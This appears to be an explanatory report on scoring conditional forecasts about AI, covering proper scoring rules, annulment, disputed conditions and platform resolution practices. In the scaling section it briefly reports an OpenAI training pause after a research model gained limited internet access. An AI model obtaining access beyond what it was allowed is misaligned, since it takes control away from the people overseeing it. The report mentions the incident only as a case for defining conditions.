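# Scoring conditional forecasts about AI when the condition is disputed

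## What a conditional forecast is and how it is normally scored

A conditional forecast gives the probability that one event will happen if another does. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert surveys collect these forecasts and later compare them with what happened, to learn which forecasters to trust. Conditional forecasts are useful for artificial intelligence because much of its future depends on choices that governments and companies have not yet made.

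Two examples of conditional forecasting questions are "If Congress passes no federal AI law by the end of 2027, will an AI accident cause at least $1 billion of damage by the end of 2029?" and "If scaling continues until the end of 2028, will AI systems be able to do most economically valuable work by the end of 2030?" (Scaling means training AI models with ever more computing power and data.) Each question has a condition, the "if" part, and an outcome, the event whose probability the forecaster gives. The condition and the outcome each have a time limit. Without a deadline, the first condition could never come true, since Congress might always pass a law later, and nobody could score the forecast.

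In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend building AI forecasts around conditional questions. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show whether any course of action would change it. A 20% chance of some event is hard to act on, and it would be more useful to know how that probability changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

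### Conditional probability

The number that a conditional forecast reports has an exact definition:

P(outcome given condition) = P(outcome and condition) / P(condition)

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them Congress passes no AI law before the deadline, and in 42 of those 60 the billion-dollar accident happens. The probability of the accident given no law is therefore 42/60, or 70%. The other 40 futures, in which Congress does pass a law, don't affect this figure. They belong to the second branch of the question, which has its own forecast. If the accident happens in 12 of those 40, its probability given a law is 30%.

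The accident happens in 54 out of 100 futures across the two branches combined. Now suppose a second forecaster agrees that there is a 60% chance of no law and a 54% chance of an accident, but thinks the two are unrelated. This forecaster would answer 54% in both branches. Two people can thus agree on the probability of each event but disagree about how the events are connected. Metaculus (2023), an online forecasting platform, said it introduced conditional questions partly to make such disagreements explicit, so that people can discuss and score them.

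A conditional forecast differs from a counterfactual. If Congress passes a law in 2027, the forecast of 70% lapses. Whether the accident would have happened if Congress had not legislated is a separate question about a world nobody will observe, and its answer can differ from the conditional one. A stock example in philosophy uses the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else almost certainly did, because somebody shot him. But most people doubt that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not.

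The gap between 70% and 30% also doesn't show that a law prevents accidents. Congress might be more likely to pass a law if AI companies already favour caution, and cautious companies would have fewer accidents with or without it. At launch, Metaculus suggested both pairs of events where one leads to the other and pairs where a single factor drives both. This is a problem for the use that Sarma and colleagues have in mind, because an official choosing a policy wants to know its effect. A later section discusses this problem.

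### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70% never exactly matches the outcome, because the event either happens or it doesn't. A scoring rule grades the forecast by turning it and the outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because forecasters respond to it.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The most obvious rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but under this rule an honest forecaster who answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who answers 5% scores 0.80. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

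The two best-known rules of this kind are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Higher is better. Metaculus rescales the log score into its Baseline score, which is zero for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecast of 70% scores as follows.

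| Rule | Outcome happens | Outcome does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Baseline score (higher is better) | +48 | −74 |

It takes only a line of algebra to see why the Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

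The last term does not depend on the report. The forecaster controls only (r − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when r equals p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 90% or 50% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25. The expected log score is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest when r equals p.

A confident mistake can score no worse than 1 under the Brier rule, but the log score has no floor, so a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened would score minus infinity. Metaculus calculates that going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. It therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which limits the worst Baseline score to −897.

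For a conditional forecast the standard method adds one step. Wait until the condition settles. If it came true, score the forecast in the usual way against the outcome. If it did not, annul the forecast, meaning that it earns no score at all. The expected score, counting an annulled forecast as zero, then becomes

P(condition) × (expected score if the condition comes true)

A forecaster with no influence over the condition cannot change the first factor, but can maximise the second by reporting an honest probability of the outcome given the condition. So the method is still proper, at least for a forecaster who has already answered and cares only about the expected score. The report later covers how annulment affects which questions people answer and how hard they work on them.

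### The called-off bet

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who in the 1930s defined probabilities by the bets a person would accept, had the same idea before forecasting websites existed. He treated conditional probability as the price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose a buyer pays q for a ticket. If Congress passes no law, the ticket pays $1 if the accident happens and nothing if it doesn't. If Congress does pass a law, the buyer gets q back.

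What is the fair price? The ticket pays $1 with probability P(outcome and condition), and refunds q with probability 1 − P(condition). For the buyer to break even on average,

q = P(outcome and condition) + q × (1 − P(condition))

and solving for q gives P(outcome and condition) / P(condition), the definition of conditional probability. With the numbers used earlier, q is 0.42/0.60, or $0.70.

A trader can also build this ticket out of simpler contracts, each of which pays $1 if some plain event happens and nothing otherwise. If market prices match the 100 futures, a contract on "no law and an accident" costs $0.42 and a contract on "a law passes" costs $0.40. Buying one of the first and seven tenths of the second costs $0.42 plus $0.28, or $0.70.

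| What happens | "No law and an accident" (one contract) | "A law passes" (0.7 of a contract) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, accident | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| No law, no accident | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A law passes | $0 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The bundle costs $0.70 and returns $0.70 if the condition fails. It is the called-off bet, with the refund paid for in advance.

This construction also keeps the conditional ticket's price consistent with the prices of the simple contracts. Suppose someone will pay $0.80 for the ticket while the simple contracts keep their prices. A trader can sell the ticket and cover every possible payment by buying one "no law and an accident" contract for $0.42 and eight tenths of a "law passes" contract for $0.32. The total is $0.74, so the trader makes $0.06 whatever happens. Such trades push the ticket's price back towards $0.70, provided enough people are trading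 all three contracts and the fees are small.

*Conditional Markets*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Robin Hanson, reaches the same result by splitting a dollar into two contracts. In Hanson's example, traders bet on whether moving troops will lead to war. One dollar is worth exactly as much as a pair of contracts, one paying $1 if the troops move and the other paying $1 if they stay. A trader who wants to bet on war given a troop movement splits some cash into such pairs, keeps the "troops stay" contracts as the refund, and swaps the "troops move" contracts for ones that pay only if the troops move and war follows. The exchange rate in that swap is the probability of war given that the troops move. A parallel swap using the "troops stay" contracts gives the probability of war given that they stay. Hanson proposes that whoever must decide about the troops should compare the two probabilities.

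### How the platforms handle conditionals now

Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and earn scores without trading, introduced its version of conditional forecasts, called "conditional pairs", in February 2023. A pair links two existing questions, the condition (the "parent") and the outcome (the "child"). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No.

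In Metaculus's example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5%, and a 44% chance if it did not. Suppose Bing falls short and Alphabet still drops below $1 trillion. Metaculus then scores only the "if not" forecast, as an ordinary question that resolved Yes, and a forecaster who had said 44% gets a Brier score of 0.31. The forecast for the case where Bing reached 5% does not affect the forecaster's score, whatever it was.

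The platform has kept this design and extended it from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament that opened in October 2023, had about 60 conditional questions, and entrants forecast both branches of each. An entrant who answered every question would have made about 120 forecasts, of which at most half could be scored.

A Metaculus question can end without a score in two ways. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. The software annuls the unused branch of a conditional pair as soon as the parent question resolves Yes or No.

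Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, used to let users run conditional markets themselves. A user would open a market on "if X happens, will Y happen?" and promise to resolve it N/A, which cancels the market and returns everyone's stake, if X did not happen. An older Manifold FAQ listed conditional markets as a valid reason to resolve N/A. Manifold now reserves N/A for moderators and staff, so creators can no longer issue the refund themselves, and it warns users not to create markets expecting an N/A resolution.

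Kalshi and Polymarket, the large real-money markets, sell contracts that look like called-off bets but pay differently, because they are bets that several outcomes will all occur. A Kalshi "combo" bundles several events into one contract. According to Kalshi's *Combos* help page, the payout is the product of the parts' settlement values, so the contract pays zero if any part settles at zero. The Yes side of Polymarket's "combinatorial positions" pays only if every part comes out as specified. Someone who buys "no AI law and an accident" loses the whole stake if a law passes, whereas a called-off bet would have returned it.

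The price of such a contract is the probability of both events together, $0.42 in the running example. A reader who mistakes it for the conditional probability, which is 0.70, will greatly underestimate the latter. Dividing the contract's price by the price of the condition gives the conditional probability, but one or both prices may often be missing. Kalshi limits combos to eligible events and prices them by asking other traders for quotes, with no guarantee that anyone will respond. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the big markets for neglecting weighty questions, such as whether American nation-building in Venezuela would work. Some of the neglected questions are conditional, some are hard to resolve, and sports betting offers the companies that run the markets easier growth.

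Some cryptocurrency organisations use conditional contracts on real assets to make decisions. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026) counted 22 such organisations, whose markets controlled $50.5 million. Galaxy is a crypto firm with an interest in the sector's growth, and the sum is small by the standards of finance.

### When people dispute the condition

Under all these arrangements, a forecast counts if its condition was met and drops out if it was not. None of them covers the case where informed people look at the same facts and disagree about whether the condition was met.

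In both AI examples, people could disagree about whether the condition was met. If Congress passes a large defence bill with a few pages on AI procurement, some may count it as a federal AI law and others may not. If companies stop enlarging their training runs but use far more computing power for each answer their models give, some people will say that scaling continued and others that it stopped in 2027, even if they agree on the size of the training runs.

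Ordinary questions have the same problem. In early 2026, traders who had watched the same Super Bowl show disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing onstage counted as a "performance". According to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket decided that it did, while Kalshi declined to settle the question and in effect gave refunds.

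Such a ruling matters more in a conditional pair because it determines which forecast counts. The forecaster in the earlier example gave the accident a 70% chance without a law and a 30% chance with one. Suppose no accident happens. If the platform rules that the defence bill was not an AI law, the 70% forecast counts and earns a Baseline score of −74. If it rules that the bill was an AI law, the 30% forecast counts and earns +48. The ruling therefore changes the score by 122 points, even though nobody disputes that no accident happened.

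The standard method has no good way to score a forecast when its condition is disputed. A platform can choose one interpretation, but then it grades some forecasters on a condition they reasonably understood differently. It can pay both sides equally, as Polymarket does in rare cases where neither answer fits. Every contract, Yes or No, then pays 50 cents, according to Polymarket's *Resolution* page, but this doesn't show whose forecast was better. Or it can score nobody, as Metaculus does when it resolves a question as Ambiguous. This spares forecasters an arbitrary penalty, but a platform that did it for every contested AI condition would base its track records mostly on conditions that were easy to check.

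## Deciding whether the condition was met

Phrases like "if no AI regulation passes" and "if scaling continues" are clear enough for conversation but too vague for scoring forecasts, which requires knowing exactly when they stop being true. A platform that scores forecasts has to word the condition so that most people would agree on whether it was met, and choose someone to rule on the remaining cases.

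### What counts as "no AI regulation"

Before anyone can settle "no AI regulation passes", the author has to decide whose laws count, which kinds of legal act count, when an act has passed, and what makes it a regulation of AI. For example, a forecaster could reasonably pick any of several passage dates for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the European Union's AI Act.

| Step | Date |
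|---|---|
| The Council of the EU adopts the final text | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 |
| A new ban starts to apply | 2 December 2026 |
| Postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply | 2 December 2027 |

*The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues, gives the Council's date. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, gives the dates of signature, publication and entry into force. If a question closed on 30 June 2026, its answer would depend on whether "passes" means adoption or entry into force.

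The choice of source can also affect the date a resolver records. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December as the day the ban took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), dated Tuesday 1 December, reports that it applies "from Tuesday". A resolver who relied on the newspaper would record the date a day early. The article also reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, so the law could be in force in those countries before anyone was ready to enforce it.

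The content of the Omnibus also leaves room for dispute. It bans AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The law also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). But it postpones by 16 months the duties on stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause on regulation. A forecaster who took "regulation" to mean heavier burdens on AI companies could still argue that the law lightened them overall. The law's official name, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, doesn't settle the dispute, because an EU regulation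 can remove duties as well as add them.

Legal duties can also take effect without anyone passing a new law. A grace period under the AI Act ended on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began. Jarovsky notes that companies with older generative AI systems had to mark their output as AI-generated from then on.

In the United States, jurisdiction and legal form cause more of the trouble. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It is a federal law that covers AI, but it's not really what most people mean when they ask whether Congress will regulate AI. California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It binds companies whose products are used nationwide, but it wouldn't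 count in a question about Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order was a federal action on AI regulation, but it was meant to reduce that regulation, and Congress never voted on it.

These choices affect the forecast as well as the ruling. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely futures, Congress passes no AI law in 60 and passes one in 40. Suppose that in 20 of those 40 the law covers only the government's own purchases of AI, and that the accident happens in 10 of those 20. A forecaster who counts procurement laws gives the accident a 70% chance without a law and 30% with one. A forecaster who counts only laws that bind AI developers treats 80 futures as having no law, 52 of them with an accident, and so answers 65% without a law and 10% with one. The two forecasters have the same beliefs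 about the future. If the platform averages their numbers, the result isn't a forecast for either version of the question.

### What counts as "scaling continues"

Scaling is about inputs, so the obvious measures are the computing power ("compute") used in the largest training run and the money that companies spend. People who ask about scaling often care more about results, which they could measure by benchmark scores or time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human.

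Compute and benchmark scores don't always rise together. A better training method raises scores without more compute, while a failed training run uses compute without raising scores. Scores also stop rising once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, even if the models keep improving.

The pauses of late 2026 are a useful test case. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continued.

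If "scaling continues" means that no leading company stops training its best models, the condition failed on 20 September. If it means that the largest training run of 2028 will be far larger than today's, an 11-day pause is irrelevant. The Anthropic delay is harder to classify, because postponing a training run is not quite the same as stopping one. The delay would decide a question about whether Anthropic starts pretraining the model in 2026, but would probably not affect a question that closes in 2028.

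Neither event appears large when measured by time horizons. The independent evaluator METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Even if Anthropic's delay froze all progress for the full six weeks, the time horizon would be only about a quarter below the trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller effect, with a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A condition such as "time horizons double at least once a year" would still be met in either case.

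The reason for a slowdown can matter as much as its size. Some people who write "if scaling continues" are asking whether companies will keep choosing to build larger models, while others are asking whether larger models will keep getting better. A company's decision to pause for safety gives the second group almost no evidence about that, yet a question worded around training runs would resolve the same way for both groups.

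### Writing a condition that can be resolved

A condition that a stranger can settle needs a threshold, a source, a date, and a fallback in case the source disappears or the facts stay unclear. The first step in repairing "no AI regulation passes" is to specify the jurisdiction and legal form. "Congress enacts no AI statute" excludes state laws, executive orders and agency actions. The procurement law would still count, so the threshold has to specify a new, enforceable duty or ban on companies that develop AI models. People would still argue about a mixed law like the Omnibus, so the condition should state that a statute adding such a duty counts even if it removes others. The table shows one way to complete both conditions. The source for the scaling condition is Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of notable models with estimates of their training compute.

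| | "No AI regulation passes" | "Scaling continues" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Congress enacts no statute that places a new enforceable duty or ban on developers of AI models. A statute that adds one counts even if it removes others. | A developer trains a model with at least ten times the compute of the largest model in the database on 1 January 2027. |
| Source | Statutes published on Congress.gov | Epoch AI's central estimate |
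| Date | The bill becomes law during 2027, Washington time, whenever its duties begin. | Training ends by 31 December 2028. The resolver reads the database on 30 June 2029. |
| Fallback | If people dispute whether a duty qualifies, three lawyers named in advance decide by majority before 31 March 2028. Otherwise the platform annuls the forecast. | If the database has closed, the resolver uses the last archived copy from 2029. If none exists, the platform annuls the forecast. |

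The date row separates the event from its confirmation because confirmation often comes late. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the market's rule, because the formal resolution came later and its timing depended on the resolution process. Similarly, a condition that is met in December but gets its official ruling in January should be dated to December.

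Even an exact date may not settle whether a condition was met. On Polymarket, traders bet more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack on 3 March and that payouts were on hold. Where hours could matter, the author should specify a time zone and whether the event or its announcement has to come before the deadline.

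Thresholds fail when an event can happen by degrees. In November 2025 Polymarket opened its US platform to a small group of testers. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the platform would launch by the end of the year, and they disagreed about whether it was now "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). AI companies also often give a model to selected testers before its general release, so a condition about a model's "release" should state who must be able to use it.

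Fallbacks should also cover outcomes that the answer options leave out. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could mark only one answer as true. A question about which company first reaches some milestone could also end in a tie.

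Question writers can catch many of these faults before a question opens by testing the draft on past events. Two people should independently decide whether, for example, the Omnibus, the Take It Down Act and the OpenAI pause would each have met the condition. If they disagree, the draft needs more work.

### What precision costs

The repaired conditions are easier to settle, but they may no longer be the ones people cared about. If Congress bars states from regulating AI and creates no duties of its own, the repaired regulation condition still holds and the "no regulation" forecast is scored, even though such a statute would change AI law more than most do. In the earlier case, where companies use their extra compute to generate answers rather than to train models, the repaired scaling condition fails even if AI keeps improving.

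The same pressure may affect which questions get asked. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) covers 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi. Adegbenro rated topics from zero to four on "settlement legibility", which is how easily a third party could word, source and settle contracts about them. Sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, politics and governance 2.52, foreign policy 1.36, and security and conflict 0.67. The platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament and four directly on the civil war in Sudan.

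That pattern fits the idea that platforms list what they can settle, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The 2023 Nigerian presidential election had only three contracts, even though elections score almost as high as football. Adegbenro also tested the idea on 131 major civic events. The most legible third were 10.1 percentage points more likely to get a contract than the least legible third, which was half the margin Adegbenro had set in advance, and Adegbenro reports the test as failed. Traders' interest matters too, since contracts on US military action in Venezuela were among the hardest to settle and still drew some of the most money. AI regulation would probably fall in the middle of the legibility scale, so platforms will probably list contracts on it, though perhaps in whichever form is easiest to check.

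One way to limit the loss is to ask forecasters for the probability of the same outcome under two or three precise versions of the condition. In the example of the 100 futures, the forecast without a law is 70% or 65% depending on the definition, and the difference hardly matters. The forecast with a law is 30% or 10%, so anyone using that number should know which kind of law it refers to. Each extra version takes forecasters' time, so this makes sense mainly for conditions that decision-makers will rely on.

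### Near-identical questions on different platforms

Platforms can make the same vague question precise in different ways. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered markets on the day's highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures.

The example comes from *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026). The law of one price is the principle that identical goods should cost the same everywhere, and "semantic non-fungibility" means that traders can't treat two contracts as interchangeable because nothing certifies that they mean the same thing. Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten real-money platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. Software narrowed the possible pairs, language models compared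 the rules, and a human annotator checked samples. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related market on another platform. Both the software and the annotator wrongly treated the New York temperature markets as the same.

Even when matched markets had the same meaning, their prices typically sat 2% to 4% away from where they should have been after trading costs, including among the most heavily traded. Gebele and Matthes attribute this to the cost of trading the gap away, since a trader who buys "Yes" on one platform and "No" on another has to tie up money in both until they settle. One should therefore expect a gap of that size when the questions agree. Someone who finds a larger gap between two AI forecasts should compare the sources, cut-off times and exception rules before concluding that the forecasters disagree about AI. The trading-cost explanation does not apply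 to Metaculus and Manifold, which the sample left out, because nobody trades for real money there.

A conditional question often uses an existing question as its condition, as Metaculus's pairs do. The existing question's full rules then determine whether the condition was met. A forecaster who reads only that question's title may have a different condition in mind from the one the platform scores.

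### Who decides

The simplest resolver is a named data source. Polymarket settles some markets on asset prices with data from Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain software. Squiffs reports in *Polymarket Taps Chainlink to Settle Price Bets* that the companies promised "near-instant" settlement in place of a process that can take hours. A named source works when somebody publishes the exact number that the condition depends on. Few AI conditions have such a source, since developers often keep their training compute secret and resolvers have to use outside estimates.

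Platform staff can handle more kinds of questions. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that Kalshi employees check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Everyone knows who is responsible for the ruling, but they have to trust one company, and its staff can look closely at only so many questions.

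Polymarket sends most of its disputes to UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on contested facts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period (two hours to two days, according to Kota), the answer stands. If someone objects, the token holders vote, which takes another two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. Programmers call a system that supplies outside facts to software an "oracle", and they call this one "optimistic" because it treats a proposal as true until someone challenges it.

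A language model can also resolve a question by reading the rule, searching the web and answering. Kota reports that a bot built by UMA costs about half a cent per question. Some questions go instead to expert panels, which a later section covers.

### The Zelenskyy suit market

A Polymarket question about clothing shows how a vote can decide what a word means. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In February 2025 he told a reporter at the White House that he would wear a suit once the war was over. He used the word *kostyum*, which in Ukrainian can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*. When Polymarket opened its first market on the subject that April, a bet that he would wear a suit was nearly a bet that the war would end, and "Yes" cost around 6 cents.

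A second market would resolve Yes if Zelenskyy was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rule and gives the resolution source as "a consensus of credible reporting". On 24 June Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers. The jacket and trousers appeared to be made of the same fabric, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*.

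DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reported that most news outlets that covered the outfit called it a suit. The "Yes" side argued that this settled the matter, because the rule relied on media reports rather than anyone's own idea of a suit. Their opponents replied that the jacket was too stylised, that Zelenskyy wore no tie, and that UMA had already ruled that a similar outfit in May was not a suit. The rule did not define a suit, or specify how many reports make a consensus or whether an earlier ruling should count.

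Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of the token holders' votes on three disputes. "No suit yet" won 92.74% of the vote in the 25 June dispute and 93.76% in the 30 June dispute. "No suit" won 93.25% in the last dispute, on 4 July. The market closed at No on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to Yes and then flipped. Yes never won a vote, so the flip was presumably a change in the proposed answer.

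The 93% majority is less decisive than it looks, because UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority, which gives each a reason to vote as they expect the others to. An earlier ruling is an obvious guide to how others will vote. Traders seem to have reasoned the same way, because "Yes" never rose above 20 cents in the final stretch. By then, someone good at predicting UMA votes could have made money without any opinion on whether the jacket met the condition. The Defiant reports that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens cast in an average vote, and that there was no proof of manipulation, which a later section discusses.

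Better wording could have prevented the argument, but the question's author would have had to choose a definition of "suit". "At least three of five named news agencies call the outfit a suit by 3 July" would probably have resolved Yes, given the coverage, while "A matching jacket and trousers, worn with a tie" would have resolved No. The clothes had seemed important because of what they might indicate about peace, and neither wording would have provided evidence about that.

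### How often people dispute a resolution

Few markets are disputed. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, reconstructed Polymarket's records and found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that settled through UMA. Their wider snapshot, which runs to the start of September 2026, contains 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposed answers, a rate of about 0.2%. One market can have several disputes, so this is not the share of markets disputed. Kota cites a higher figure, about 1.5% of UMA proposals.

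Conditions about AI will probably be disputed more often than the typical Polymarket market, since many of those markets concern matches and cryptocurrency prices, which seldom leave much to argue about. In the data that Jia and colleagues collected, sports markets outnumber political ones by more than seven to one. Yet politics accounts for 20.4% of disputed events in the count by Wen and colleagues, and sports for 31.5%. Together, these figures suggest that a political market is about five times as likely as a sports market to end in a dispute. The estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different periods and sort markets differently. Dispute counts also leave out people who disagree with a proposed answer but don't think it worth risking money to challenge it. Disputes can involve large sums. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of disputed events at $972 million.

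Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules and dates alone. On 1,098 events, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that disputes come mainly from messy events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. The test doesn't establish this, because a model that sees only the rule may miss an ambiguity that better wording would have removed. For example, the word "suit" seems clear until people have to decide whether a particular jacket counts.

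### How accurate language models are as resolvers

The most quoted figures come from Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. Chainlink built a resolver on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, gave it web pages as evidence, and compared its answers with the official results of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with more than $100,000 of trading. The resolver matched 89.3% of the official results overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. It had trouble with the order of events and with counting, such as determining whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in a month. Chainlink sells services of this kind, so it had an interest in a good result.

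Disputed markets are a harder test and closer to the problem of AI conditions. Wen and colleagues asked five models to resolve 259 disputed markets using only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, in 89.6% of cases, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search least often, in 71.4%. But these rates measure agreement with UMA, which isn't necessarily right. A model that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit would be marked wrong, although most of the press would have agreed with it.

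Kota combined three models, all small or older, to settle 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same evidence. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best model alone, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76% because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had given confidently. Accuracy was above 92% on questions about sports and finance, and below 67% on those about companies and cryptocurrency.

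Newer models are more capable than all the ones in these tests and would probably score higher. But when a condition leaves something unspecified, such as whether a procurement law counts, even a more capable model can only choose an interpretation, as a human resolver would.

Kota's most useful finding is that when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. The overall figure implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest, which Kota would send to people. A platform could do the same with its conditions, using models to settle the clear cases and paying people to rule on the ones where the models disagree.

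## What annulment does to scores and incentives

Annulling a forecast because its condition failed or is disputed does not affect the forecaster's score, but the possibility of annulment changes forecasters' incentives. The more likely annulment is, the less a forecaster gains from an accurate forecast. If annulment is more likely after some outcomes than others, an honest forecast no longer earns the best expected score.

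### Smaller rewards for accuracy

The standard rule multiplies an ordinary score by a switch:

recorded score = A × S(forecast, outcome)

S is any strictly proper score, such as the Brier or log score, and A is 1 if the condition came true and 0 if it didn't. Multiplying S by A scales every report's expected score by P(condition), so the rule stays strictly proper as long as the condition has some chance of coming true and the forecast can't affect whether it does. A later section covers decision markets, where forecasts can affect the condition.

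The multiplier does change how much accuracy is worth. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports r gives up, on average,

P(condition) × (r − p)²

Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% loses 0.04 if the condition is certain to come true, 0.024 if it has a 60% chance, and 0.002 if it has a 5% chance.

Annulment also reduces the reward for research. Suppose a day of research would move a forecaster from an uninformed 50% to a well-founded 70%. On an ordinary question, this improves the expected Brier score by 0.04. On a question whose condition has a 5% chance of being met, the expected improvement is a twentieth as large, so a forecaster with limited time should spend the day on another question. Yet officials may most want help with unlikely conditions, such as a treaty that halts large training runs, because they have little experience with them.

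Unlikely conditions also reduce the expected penalty for extreme claims. If a forecaster who believes 70% announces 99%, the exaggeration lowers their expected Baseline score on Metaculus by about 112 points when the condition is certain, but by only 5.6 points when it has a 5% chance. In the 5% case, the forecast goes on record as wrong only if the condition comes true and the outcome does not, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. Any attention the bold number attracts comes immediately. A forecaster who answers 20 such questions with unrelated conditions has a 36% chance of never receiving a score.

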